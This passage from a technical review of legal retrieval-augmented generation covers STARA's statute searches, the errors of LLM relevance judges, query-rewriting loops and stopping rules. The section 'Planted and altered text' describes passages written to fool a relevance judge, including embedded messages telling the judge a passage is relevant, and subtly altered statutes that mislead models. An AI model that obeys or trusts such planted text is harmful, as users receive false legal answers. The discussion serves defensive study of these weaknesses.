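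If both STARA and the government survey missed a law, nobody rechecked the question during the review, and the shared mistake counted as a correct "no". STARA's true accuracy could therefore be below its corrected score of 92%.

The tools also received different prompts. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters, while the full question about farm workers came with more than 1,500 characters of explanation. Afane and colleagues say they shortened the background and kept the questions identical, but one printed example contradicts this. The prompt for STARA and Lexis+ AI is about whether a state has special provisions on alcohol and drugs, while the Westlaw AI prompt is about whether earlier employers count when a state disqualifies someone for gross misconduct. This may be a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt, they scored Westlaw AI on a different question.

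Lexis+ AI could take the full text, so prompt length can't explain its score. But its answers depended on how many states were selected. When the researchers asked 24 test questions about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The main test used the 50-state setting, while STARA had keyword filters that the researchers had written for each group of five questions.

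The comparison with standard RAG is also uncertain. The abstract gives standard RAG's accuracy as 70%, while the table gives 66% and attributes it to the best system from the earlier study. In Hariri and Ho's results, 66% is the average, and the best combination reached 72%. Before correction, STARA therefore leads the average by 17 points but the best combination by only about 11. The earlier systems also used 2024 models, so the lead may not come entirely from STARA's design.

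Commercial products have changed since the test. In April 2026, UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compared a newer Lexis survey feature with Westlaw's tool on a single topic and found that the two tools returned different results for several states. It didn't measure accuracy. Vals AI (2025), which tests AI products, reported that all the tools in its study struggled with a 50-state question. That result supports the view that such surveys are hard for ordinary systems, but it doesn't confirm STARA's score.

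### Running time and when the search is worth it

STARA took about 20 minutes to answer five questions for one state. At that rate, five questions for all 50 states would take almost 17 hours. The full benchmark had eight such groups of questions, which would take about 133 hours in sequence or 33 hours with four tasks running at once. A person waiting for an answer about an appeal deadline needs a faster system.

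Searching a single body of law takes much less time. The survey of San Francisco's commissions covered 16 million words of ordinances and resolutions in 20 minutes and cost 86 cents in computing. Surani and colleagues estimated that the same search would take a person 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000. They based this estimate on two city employees who searched part of the code for about two hours and found 60% and 86% of the known bodies there.

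These figures exclude the work that follows the search. STARA also found 528 reports that San Francisco's laws require (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, 2025). City lawyers and departments then had to decide which still served a purpose. Apolitical, a platform for public servants, reports that checking the results, consulting departments and writing the proposal took about as long as it would have without AI.

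The resulting ordinance ran to 362 pages. The city's Board of Supervisors passed it 7 to 4 in July 2026 (Mission Local, 2026). One opponent objected to auditing the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. STARA could find that reporting duty, but whether to relax it was a political decision.

An exhaustive search is worth the time when the task is to find every provision of a certain kind and missing one would have serious consequences. *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) used STARA for such a search, looking for reporting requirements in 500 million words of state law. New York's government has since used the results to help agencies decide which reports to drop, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026).

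For a single question with one or two governing sections, a short list from a good retriever is usually enough. Searching the full code could make sense if many later answers use the results. An organization that often handles federal appeals could have STARA list every provision that sets or changes a deadline, ask a lawyer to check the list, and have its question-answering system search that list first. The organization would have to repeat the search whenever the law changed, and include court rules such as Rule 4(a)(4) as well as the statutes.

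## What relevance judges wrongly accept and reject

Language models used as relevance judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but most of them accept too many irrelevant passages, especially ones that share words with the question. This is a particular problem for statutes, because neighboring provisions use much of the same vocabulary.

### Passages that repeat the question's words

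Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, compared nine models from 2023 and 2024 with human assessors on 129 web search queries and 4,222 passages. The queries and passages came from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's assessors had graded each passage from 0 to 3. Grades of 2 and 3 counted as relevant, and 33% of the passages received one of these grades.

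Most of the larger models agreed with the assessors about as closely as people had agreed with one another in earlier studies. The kinds of mistakes varied widely, even for the same model with a different prompt. The last two columns of the table follow from the published precision figures:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Relevant passages rejected | Irrelevant passages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
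| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 79% | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-4, explanation before the grade | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 73% | 11% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B, basic prompt | 66% | 7% | 48% |
| Command-R+, basic prompt | 49% | 1% | 77% |

Alaofi and colleagues conclude that a model's "not relevant" labels are more reliable than its "relevant" ones. GPT-4o was correct in 84% of its rejections and 69% of its acceptances. But two-thirds of the passages were irrelevant, so a judge could be right about most of its rejections and still discard many relevant passages. GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the table, discarded a third of the relevant passages, and a filter with that error rate would often remove the governing section.

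Wrongly accepted passages tended to contain the query's words. On average, GPT-4's false acceptances contained 80% of those words, compared with 69% for the passages it correctly rejected. To test whether the words caused the errors, the researchers added the query to passages of random words. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the highest grade, while GPT-4o mostly avoided this error. Adding the query to real but irrelevant passages misled the models more, although GPT-4 usually raised the grade only to 1.

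### High confidence in wrong judgments

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same leniency in four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In yes-or-no judgments, the models rated 19% to 45% of TREC passages too high and only 2% to 11% too low.

The models' confidence was of little use for spotting these errors. In yes-or-no judgments, every model was more than 95% confident on average, whether it was right or wrong. Raising the threshold on a model's "yes" score from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore probably remove few of the false acceptances. Asking for grades from 0 to 3, and counting only 2 and 3 as relevant, helped more. The models overrated fewer passages this way than when they answered yes or no.

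Yu and colleagues also changed the wording of passages while keeping the meaning. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference to the grades, but shortened versions received lower ones. In another test, they added one sentence to irrelevant passages. When that sentence answered the question without using any of its words, the passage usually received a grade of 1 or 2, and rarely a 3. Adding a sentence that only listed the question's words also raised the grades, and in some models the increase was about as large.

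Models can be stricter than people at other kinds of judging. Chae and colleagues had a model grade answers about fire-safety law against the agency's official answers. The model rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. Unlike a relevance judge, it had an official answer to compare with.

### The dispute over model-made relevance judgments

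Search researchers disagree about whether LLMs should judge relevance in evaluations of search systems. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that LLMs should not write the answer key. A system's score measures its agreement with the key, so no system can score higher than the key itself. If a new system finds a relevant document that the key marks as irrelevant, the system loses points. When a model writes the key, any search system better than that model looks worse than it is. The evaluation also becomes circular if the search system contains the same model. Soboroff makes an exception for models that have information the tested systems lack, such as human judgments on the same questions.

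The best reply comes from a study that Soboroff co-wrote, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024). The study ranked 77 entries from 19 teams in a TREC evaluation, once with grades from GPT-4o and once with grades from NIST's assessors. On 27 questions, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4o was more lenient, marking an average of 108 passages per question as irrelevant, compared with 172 for the assessors, but this hardly changed which search systems ranked higher.

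Some of the disagreements were probably human mistakes. For a question about cancer rates on the "east coast", an assessor gave the highest grade to a document about people of Eastern European heritage, but GPT-4o rejected it.

Soboroff writes that if people believed a model was a good judge of relevance, they would use it as the search system. A relevance filter does roughly that, so his argument about the answer key is not an objection to filtering. But his warning about circularity applies when designers test a filter. If the same model with the same prompt writes the answer key, the filter will appear to have nearly perfect precision and recall, whatever its real errors. People who know the law should therefore write the key.

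Individual errors matter more when an LLM judge filters passages than when it compares systems. Comparing systems averages out many of these errors, but a filtering error affects the answer to one person's question. In the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, the average tau fell to 0.55 on single questions. That figure is still based on rankings of systems, so it isn't an error rate for keeping or discarding passages.

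Upadhyay and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a filter. On a separate set of questions, it removed passages it labeled irrelevant before assessment, which cut the assessors' work by about 40%. Because the assessors never saw the removed passages, this part of the study can't show how many of them were relevant.

### Why statutes are harder than web passages

Two neighboring legal provisions may differ in a single condition, such as who the parties are, whereas web passages on unrelated topics share little vocabulary. In the Veterans Affairs appeal, both the question and § 2107(a) mention a civil judgment and a notice of appeal. The opening clause of § 2107(b) uses none of those words, and its list of parties says "a United States agency" where the question names the Department of Veterans Affairs. If a system judges the two subsections separately, the overlap in wording favors the 30-day rule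 in (a), and the judge may grade (b) too low. Splitting (b) into smaller pieces gives the judge even less text at a time.

Studies suggest that near misses are hard to judge. *TRUE* (2025), a method for relevance judgments, reached a kappa of roughly 0.20 to 0.45 with human labels on general search data. *ARHN* (2026) asked models which passages that closely resemble a correct result did answer the query. On 500 such passages, agreement with two human assessors rose with model size, but only from a kappa of 0.31 with an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.37 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

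Legal experts disagree about close cases. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested classifiers that detect when a French court relies on a provision without naming it. The false positive rate was 14.3% on cases where the experts had disagreed and 8.4% where they had agreed. Some of an LLM judge's apparent errors may therefore reflect ambiguity in the law.

### How often judges reject legal texts that experts consider relevant

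*NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro et al., 2026) provides some evidence on false rejection of legal texts. The study used 812 pairs, each consisting of one of 46 queries and a legal act issued by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors graded the pairs as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. Three models then graded the same pairs on the same scale, each with two prompts.

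The models' agreement with individual auditors ranged from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.53, while the auditors agreed with one another at about 0.55 to 0.73. The clearest results concern the pairs on which all the auditors agreed:

| Model and prompt | Irrelevant acts graded irrelevant (of 360) | Relevant acts given the top grade (of 66) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grade only | 77% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reason first | 76% | 82% |
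| GPT-5 mini, grade only | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini, reason first | 53% | 86% |
| Sabiazinho-4, grade only | 62% | 86% |
| Sabiazinho-4, reason first | 48% | 85% |

A filter that kept only acts with the top grade would have discarded 14% to 29% of the acts that every auditor considered relevant. A filter that also kept partially relevant acts would have discarded fewer, but the published figures don't show how many. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 for a reason before the grade led it to identify 7 more of the 66 relevant acts, but also to make 5 more errors on the 360 irrelevant ones. The same change made Sabiazinho-4 much more lenient toward irrelevant acts, so the benefit depends on the model.

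These rates do not apply directly to single sections, because the models read whole acts and the queries were short phrases such as "rules of procedure" rather than questions with facts. An act on the right subject can count as relevant in this test even if none of its provisions would govern a particular case.

Fernandes and colleagues also used the model judgments to rank 15 search systems. The rankings were often close to those from human judgments on measures that reward putting relevant acts near the top, but they were less reliable on precision and recall, the measures that matter for a filter.

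### Groups of easily confused statutes

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell similar statutes apart. It groups easily confused provisions of Chinese criminal law, such as those on smuggling or on bribery by public officers. For each case, a model had to select every provision in a group that applied, or none if none did.

Their system, LexGuard, is built on GPT-5.2 and works in three steps:

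1. A model converts each statute into formal conditions, such as who acted, what they did, what they intended and which exceptions exist.
2. Two agents, one prompted as a prosecutor and the other as a defense lawyer, extract facts from the case and propose statutes.
3. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, tests each proposed statute against the facts.

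The third step includes a check called reverse verification, which starts from the statute and tests whether the extracted facts satisfy each of its conditions. A typical judge starts from the facts and decides whether a statute seems to fit. The solver discards a statute if any required condition fails. If several statutes pass, priority rules favor the more specific ones.

For the two appeal deadlines, leaving bankruptcy aside, the conditions would look roughly like this:

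- § 2107(a) applies if a court has entered judgment in a civil case AND no party is covered by subsection (b).
- § 2107(b) applies if a court has entered judgment in a civil case AND a party is the United States, one of its agencies or a covered official.

When the Department of Veterans Affairs is a party, the first rule fails and the second succeeds, even if their wording is similar. This works only if the formal version of (a) includes the exception in (b).

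The researchers distinguish two errors. An omission is missing at least one governing statute in the group, and a wrong similar selection is choosing a statute from the group that does not apply. A model that chooses § 2107(a) when only § 2107(b) applies makes both errors, while a model that chooses nothing makes only an omission. For a filter, an omission corresponds to a false rejection and a wrong selection to a false acceptance.

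The results cover only cases in which at least one statute in the group applied:

| Method | Exact selection | Omission | Wrong similar statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58.57% | 39.39% | 6.39% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning instructions | 55.75% | 42.20% | 6.39% |
| GPT-5.2 with examples | 62.53% | 35.29% | 7.54% |
| LexGuard | 88.71% | 9.68% | 1.61% |

On its own, GPT-5.2 omitted governing statutes about six times as often as it chose wrong ones. This is the opposite of the leniency in the web studies, possibly because the model was selecting from a group instead of judging each text separately. Most of LexGuard's improvement came from fewer omissions.

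On ordinary court cases, the benefit was smaller. In one collection, LexGuard raised precision for provisions that define offenses from 71% to 81%, but recall fell from 81% to 77%. In a second collection, both rose slightly. Without the solver, the combined score for these provisions fell from 79% to 61%, below the plain model's 70%, so the solver's formal check appears to be essential.

The comparison on confusing statutes also has weaknesses. Each group in which LexGuard made errors had only three or four cases, and LexGuard got every case wrong in three of these groups, including the smuggling group. The breakdown shows 28 cases with errors, which would be 11.29% of about 248 cases. No whole number of cases out of 248 gives GPT-5.2's score of 58.57%, so the two systems may not have been tested on the same set.

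LexGuard was tested on choosing statutes for criminal cases, so those tests don't show how well it would filter search results. It averaged ten model calls, 107 seconds and about eight cents per case. One of its prompts also instructs the model to choose "the most reasonable default" when a fact is missing. In a question-answering system, the model could then assume that no motion restarted the time to appeal, when it should ask the user.

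The solver can also reach a wrong result from wrong facts. In the paper's worked example, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine. The printed judgment mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, but no criminal conviction. Both agents reported previous convictions anyway. The solver then accepted Article 65, which increases the punishment for people who reoffend after a prison sentence and so does not apply to the facts printed in the paper.

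### When the judge repeats the generator's mistakes

LexGuard's two agents had opposing roles but used the same base model, and they made the same factual mistake. A relevance judge and a generator that share a model could fail in a similar way. If the model misunderstands a condition in a statute, the judge may keep the section and the generator may then misapply it.

Suppose that, without a filter, a generator would misapply 30% of similar but inapplicable sections, and that the judge wrongly accepts 20% of all such sections. If the two errors are independent, filtering reduces the share misapplied from 30% to 6%, but if the generator misapplies every section that the judge wrongly accepts, the share falls only to 20%.

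*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that such overlap is common. The study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher between more accurate models, even from different developers. Using another developer's model as the judge should therefore reduce shared errors, but two strong models may still make many of the same ones. Amiraz and colleagues similarly found that the same irrelevant passages tend to mislead different models.

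LLM judges may also favor their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarizes several studies that found judges preferred answers from their own model family. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) found that judges sometimes preferred their own incorrect answers, and that aligning their judgments with those of a group of models reduced this preference.

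More recent results are less consistent. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no measurable preference in three model families after accounting for differences in answer quality. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested answers in retrieval-augmented systems after introducing false claims into the material, and found no robust evidence that judges broadly missed such errors in answers from their own model.

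These four studies are about judges that grade answers. A relevance judge reads statutes, which no model wrote, so a preference for its own writing is less of a concern than a misreading of the law that it shares with the answering model. Using the same model to judge relevance and to answer can still be useful, since the models that Wang and colleagues tested sometimes used passages they had rejected when asked separately.

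The best way to choose a judge is to test it together with the generator on questions whose governing sections are known. The important figure is how often the generator misapplies sections that the judge wrongly accepts. A less accurate judge from another developer could be the better choice if its errors overlap less with the generator's and it doesn't reject too many governing sections.

### Planted and altered text

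Someone who wants a passage to reach the generator can exploit the weaknesses described above by writing it to look relevant to likely questions, much as website owners write pages to rank highly in search engines. Alaofi and colleagues also tested passages containing a message to the judge saying that the passage was relevant. Most of the larger models resisted this better than added query words, but some smaller models did not.

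Altered legal text is harder for a relevance judge to catch because it can be on topic and still be false. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, with the official texts, and with subtly altered versions:

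| Model | From memory | Official texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Although the instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading, three of the four models in the table scored below the 25% expected from guessing when given the altered texts. Small amounts of altered text also lowered accuracy. With a fifth of the text altered, GPT-OSS 20B answered about 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% from memory.

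Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more easily misled. The largest open-weight model did score lowest with altered texts, but the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, did worse than Qwen3 8B, so size doesn't fully explain the results. The models that scored highest with the official texts tended to score lowest with the altered ones, which suggests that relying closely on the supplied text helps a model when the text is correct but also makes it easier to mislead.

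The test had no search step and no relevance judge. A judge would probably have accepted most of the altered texts, since they still concerned the right laws. Using a different model as the judge wouldn't solve this, because the false wording may look just as plausible to it. Detecting the changes requires comparing each text with the official one.

The risk depends mainly on who can put text into the collection:

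| Collection | Who can add or change text | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed copy of official statutes | The operator and the official publisher | Outdated versions, copying errors, similar provisions |
| Files uploaded by users | The user and anyone who wrote or edited the files | Altered quotations, text aimed at the judge |
| Open web search | Anyone who can publish a page | Planted text, false or outdated summaries |

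A system that searches only a fixed copy of the official code is much less exposed to deliberate manipulation, because outsiders can't add passages to that copy. It is still exposed to accidental matches, such as those caused by the words § 2107(a) shares with questions about appeal deadlines.

Many systems search both user uploads and official legal texts. A tenant might upload a landlord's letter that misquotes a statute, and the system might retrieve both the letter and the real provision. The judge should keep the letter because it is relevant to what the landlord claims. The generator should treat it as evidence of the landlord's position and rely only on the official text for the law.

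## Rewriting the query and searching again

In *Fishing for Answers*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2025) attributed 48% of an ordinary system's failures on questions about government documents to searches that never returned the needed passage. A second search with a different query may find the passage if the judge detects that the first search failed and the new query is still about the same legal question.

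### The search loop

The basic loop has four steps and a limit of *n* rounds:

1. Retrieve the *k* highest-scoring sections for the current query. In the first round, the query is the user's question.
2. Ask the judge about each section and keep the ones it accepts.
3. If at least one section passes, send the accepted sections and the user's question to the generator, and stop.
4. If none passes, have a language model rewrite the query and return to step 1. After *n* rounds with no accepted section, abstain.

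The weak point is step 3, because the system rewrites the query only after the judge has rejected everything the search returned. If the search in the Veterans Affairs appeal misses § 2107(b) and the judge accepts § 2107(a), the loop ends in the first round with the 30-day rule.

The loop has two well-known forerunners outside law. Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the generator to write special markers, including one that triggers a search when the model predicts that more text would help. Corrective RAG, from 2024, uses a small separate model to score the retrieved documents and searches the web when all the scores are low.

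### LegalRAG and the Bangladesh police gazettes

*LegalRAG* (Kabir, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) builds the loop by prompting an ordinary language model, which avoids the training that Self-RAG requires. Its collection is 13 Bangladesh Police Gazettes from 2016 to 2023, with 81 pages in a mix of Bangla and English. The gazettes contain official notices on subjects such as arrest procedures, training and specialized police units.

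Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, judges relevance and rewrites the question. It reads the question with the retrieved passages and sends them to the generator if it judges them relevant. Otherwise, it is instructed to rewrite the question without changing its meaning, and the system searches again. The cycle repeats at most three times.

For the test, GPT-4o wrote 168 questions and answers from the gazettes, and two of the researchers removed inaccurate ones. Some questions contained spelling mistakes or dialect, and some had no answer in the documents. Two law students and a legal assistant rated each response from 1 to 5 on a scale that combined correctness with grammar and style. The researchers also measured how similar each response was in meaning to the reference answer, where 1 is the maximum:

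| Generator | Rating without the loop | Rating with the loop | Similarity without | Similarity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.77 | 3.09 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.41 | 3.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.02 | 3.28 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Ratings rose by about 0.3 points with every generator. On the raters' scale, 3 means partially correct and 4 means mostly correct, so even the best combination averaged below "mostly correct". Statistical questions gained the most, with their similarity score rising from 0.68 to 0.80 with Llama 3.1.

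Answers to questions that the documents do not cover barely improved. Their similarity score stayed at 0.45 with Llama 3.1 and rose by only 0.03 with the other two generators. A judge should help most on these questions, since it ought to reject every passage in every round. Kabir and colleagues found that the systems tended to answer these questions wrongly and with high confidence. The small judge may have accepted irrelevant passages, or the system may have passed the last results to the generator after the third failure. The paper does not state what happens then. Similarity is also a crude measure here, since a correct refusal can differ in wording from the reference.

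The study compared the whole loop with no loop. It didn't test the judge without rewriting or report how many questions needed a second search, so most of the gain could have come from removing distracting passages in the first round. The results are evidence that the loop improved answers on a very small collection. The researchers didn't count false citations, so the results don't show whether the loop reduced invented or misapplied ones.

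### What three rounds can achieve

A simple model shows how much the loop depends on the judge. Suppose that each round has a 54% chance of passing the governing section to the generator, for example because the search finds it 60% of the time and the judge keeps it 90% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, the judge accepts only wrong sections with probability *f*, which ends the loop. Otherwise it rejects everything and the system searches again. The chance of going on to another round is therefore:

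*c* = 0.46 × (1 − *f*)

After three rounds, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

- Governing section passed: 0.54 × (1 + *c* + *c*²)
- Only wrong sections passed: 0.46 × *f* × (1 + *c* + *c*²)
- Nothing passed: *c*³

| *f* | Governing section passed, one round | Governing section passed, three rounds | Only wrong sections passed, three rounds | Nothing passed, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
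| 0.9 | 54% | 57% | 43% | Under 1% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 86% | 7% | 7% |

With a lenient judge, the later rounds seldom happen, so raising the limit on rounds doesn't help much. At *f* = 0.5, the judge would pass the governing section only 70% of the time, even with unlimited rounds.

It is hard to keep *f* low because it covers all the sections in a round. With ten sections and the 20% false acceptance rate assumed earlier, *f* would be 0.89. GPT-4o's rate of 15% in the web search tests by Alaofi and colleagues would give an *f* of about 0.8. An *f* of 0.1 with ten sections would require a false acceptance rate of about 1%.

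The model also assumes that the rounds are independent, so a failed search doesn't change the next one's chance of success. In practice, rounds share the same question, collection and search model, and usually the same rewriter and judge. If the judge wrongly rejects the governing section once, it will probably do so again when a new query retrieves it.

Results from *LegalMALR*, a multi-round search system for Chinese statutes, show how strong this dependence can be. The system was run eight times on each of 1,234 questions. For 285 questions (23%), no run found every needed article, and 207 of these were consistently wrong. If each run had an independent 54% chance of success, only about 0.2% of questions would fail all eight times.

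The loop works less well when some questions are harder than others, even if the average success rate in the first round is the same. Suppose 60% of questions have an 80% chance of success in each round and the other 40% have a 15% chance. The first-round average is still 54%, but with *f* at 0.1, three rounds pass the governing section in 72% of cases instead of 86%, because the later rounds consist mostly of hard questions. To do better than this, a rewrite has to fix the reason the first search failed, such as a missing legal term.

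### Adding legal terms and keeping the original question

People often describe a problem in words that the statute doesn't use. In *Exploiting LLMs' Reasoning Capability to Infer Implicit Concepts in Legal Information Retrieval*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked language models for legal terms related to questions about the Japanese Civil Code and added the terms to a keyword search. With terms from Gemini, recall in the first 30 results rose from 76% to 84% on one set of questions and from 83% to 85% on another.

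Replacing the question with a full rewrite was less successful. The researchers combined the keyword search with a second ranking model that read either the original question or the rewrite. A third version used a separate model for each. On F2, which favors recall, the original scored 0.831, the rewrite 0.820 and both together 0.845. On the next year's questions, the scores were 0.736, 0.705 and 0.764. *LawCompass* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the question by adding three to five legal concepts, also searches with both versions, and merges the results.

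Rewriting can also spoil a search that was working. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) reports that, on 648 finance questions, rewriting worsened the results for 34.7%, improved them for 18.8% and made no difference to the rest. Nearly all the rewrites replaced some words, and the paper's explanation is that this helped when it moved the query toward the vocabulary of the collection and hurt when it moved the query away. This is a reason to translate everyday language into statutory terms but leave a question alone if it already uses them. The basic loop reduces the risk of spoiling a good search because it rewrites only after a search has failed.

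### Several legal readings of one question

One rewrite may not be enough when a question raises several issues. LegalMALR gives the example of someone who asks whether eating a protected animal in extreme hunger is a crime. The wording points to wildlife law, but the answer depends on the defense of necessity in criminal law.

LegalMALR therefore searches with several readings of the question. In each round, a planner chooses one of five ways to rewrite it:

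- put colloquial wording into legal terms
- add legally important conditions that the user left implicit
- split the question into separate issues
- look for procedural or other supporting provisions
- repair wording that points to the wrong area of law

A single model with 4 billion parameters plays all these roles, with a different prompt for each. The system pools the results of every search, so a poor rewrite doesn't discard what an earlier query found. The planner stops when another reading seems unlikely to add much, or after four rounds. The system averaged two searches per question.

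The main test used 118 difficult questions with about seven relevant articles each. A single search put 63% of the relevant articles among its first 14 results. The pooled results, which also averaged about 14 articles, contained 70%. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding relevant articles and subtracting a small penalty for each round. This raised recall to 75%.

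Recall in the first ten results was only 56% when the search stopped after the first rewrite. An ordinary search with the original question reached 60%, although it drew on more candidates. The first rewrite tended to narrow the question to one issue, and later rewrites covered the issues it had left out.

Much of the final performance comes from a larger model, Qwen-Max, which selects ten articles from the pool. On 309 simpler questions, a single search followed by Qwen-Max found 81.0% of the needed articles, compared with 82.0% for the multi-round search. On the difficult questions, the figures were 63.3% and 68.4%. Using several readings of a question therefore seems to help mainly when the question has several issues. The gain on difficult questions could also be overstated, because the single search's scores before Qwen-Max almost exactly match those of a weaker search model elsewhere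 in the paper.

### Searching with remembered articles

A model can also generate the text of provisions based on its training, and the system can use that text as the query. The wording may be wrong, but it often shares terms with the real provision. The generator receives only what the search returns, so an invented provision can misdirect the search but doesn't enter the prompt as a source.

Sakakibara, Li and Yoshioka (2026), in *大規模言語モデルを用いた End-to-Endの法令あてはめとその出力を利用した検索拡張手法の検証*, tried this on 182 true-or-false questions about the Civil Code from two Japanese bar exams. They first gave each model the top five articles from a keyword search with the question. Then they added the top three articles from a search with the provision the model remembered, along with provisions linked by clauses that apply one article's rules to another situation. The table gives the share of correct answers:

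| Model | Exam | Search with the question | With remembered articles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 2023 | 80.7% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 2024 | 71.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama 4 | 2023 | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 | 2024 | 79.5% | 72.6% |

Better retrieval can't explain most of the one large gain. Correct answers rose from 52 to 61 out of 73, but the search found every needed article for only one more question, 46 instead of 45. Retrieving 15 articles with the question alone worked about as well for gpt-oss, which scored 87.2% on the first exam and 80.8% on the second. On the 2024 questions, Llama 4 became less accurate when it received more articles by either method, possibly because the extra ones distracted it.

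A Korean system had much better results. In *KoBLEX*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model write several provisions in the style of real statutes, then used each one as a search query. One of their questions concerns a person who forged an official document and another who bought and used it. Separate provisions of the Criminal Act cover forging and using, so two model-written provisions make better queries than one question about both people.

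With GPT-4o, this method's F1 score for finding the right provisions was 38 points higher than a single standard search's. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so part of the gain probably came from a later step in which a model selects the most relevant provisions. GPT-4o also drafted the 226 test questions from the statutes, which may have made the provisions easier for it to recall.

### Deciding when to stop

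Stopping at the first accepted section is a poor rule for questions that need several provisions. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Law*, keep a list of legal elements, the points that a lawyer must settle before giving advice. In a dispute over a dismissal, for example, these include whether an employment relationship existed and whether the ground for dismissal was lawful. After each round, the system calculates:

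Element coverage = elements with enough support / all elements

The system stops when coverage reaches 85% and at least 70% of the retrieved evidence relates to at least one element. It also stops when two rounds in a row add almost nothing, or after seven rounds. Until then, it chooses whether to search for statutes, search for cases or ask the user for a missing fact.

For the Veterans Affairs appeal, the list could include the date of judgment, whether a US agency is a party, and whether a motion restarted the time to appeal. Section 2107(a) alone would leave the last two unresolved, so the search would continue. But the 85% threshold can let the system stop too early, because six out of seven elements meet it even if the missing one decides the case.

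Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 50 synthetic cases in Chinese labor law, with the elements supplied in advance. When a language model chose each next step, the system covered every element in an average of 3.4 rounds. When fixed rules chose the step, it covered 78% of them in 4.7 rounds.

These figures don't measure legal accuracy. The system links evidence to elements by matching characters and legal terms, so a similar but inapplicable provision could count as support. Comparison systems that always searched three, five or seven times scored zero only because they kept no record of elements, so their scores don't show whether they found the right law.

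In the 11 cases where the fixed rules had failed, their coverage stayed at zero whether the system ran one round or seven. When a model called Qwen-Plus chose the steps, coverage was 55% after one round and reached 100% after a second round with a better query. Forcing the system to continue for seven rounds nearly quadrupled the number of tokens without increasing coverage.

A model can also learn when to stop searching. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide after each search whether to look for statutes, look for court cases or stop. They first trained it to imitate example searches by another model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and useful evidence and to penalize repetitive searching.

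In one example, a user asks whether a debtor who misses a court's 25-day payment deadline automatically goes on a blacklist. The first search found the general rule, which depends on whether the debtor can pay. The model then searched for the meaning of that condition, exemptions, and a court decision applying the rules. The basic loop could have stopped after the first search, because the general rule was clearly relevant.

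On LawBench, a set of 20 Chinese legal tasks, the full system scored 57.4 out of 100. A version that always searched once scored 54.0, and one that always searched three times scored 54.7. This supports letting the model decide how many times to search, although the fixed versions also used different prompts. The full system searched more on harder tasks, averaging 1.2 to 1.7 searches for knowledge and understanding and 3.1 to 4.3 for reasoning, drafting and consultation.

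With the same combination of keyword and vector search, the trained model averaged 59.6 on two benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for the untrained one. Reranking the results raised the trained model's average to 60.3. On LawBench, Legal-R1 used about twice as many tokens per question as the untrained model (10,862 versus 5,197). Nearly all the benefit of training came from imitation. In a separate comparison, imitation raised the average from 54.7 to 60.0, and reinforcement learning added only 0.3 points. The benchmarks don't count false citations, so higher scores may not mean fewer false citations.

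A larger first search may make some of these rounds unnecessary. On 1,000 questions about government documents, Lin and colleagues replaced the usual five passages with as many as would fit within a token limit, and the average score rose from 81.0 to 87.5 out of 100. A rule-based filter that matched dates, places and names raised it further, to 91.0, while using a language model to trim irrelevant text raised it only to 88.5. They also found that in multi-round search, the more text a model had accumulated, the less likely it was to search again, so they let the model delete passages it no longer needed.

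### When a rewrite changes the legal question

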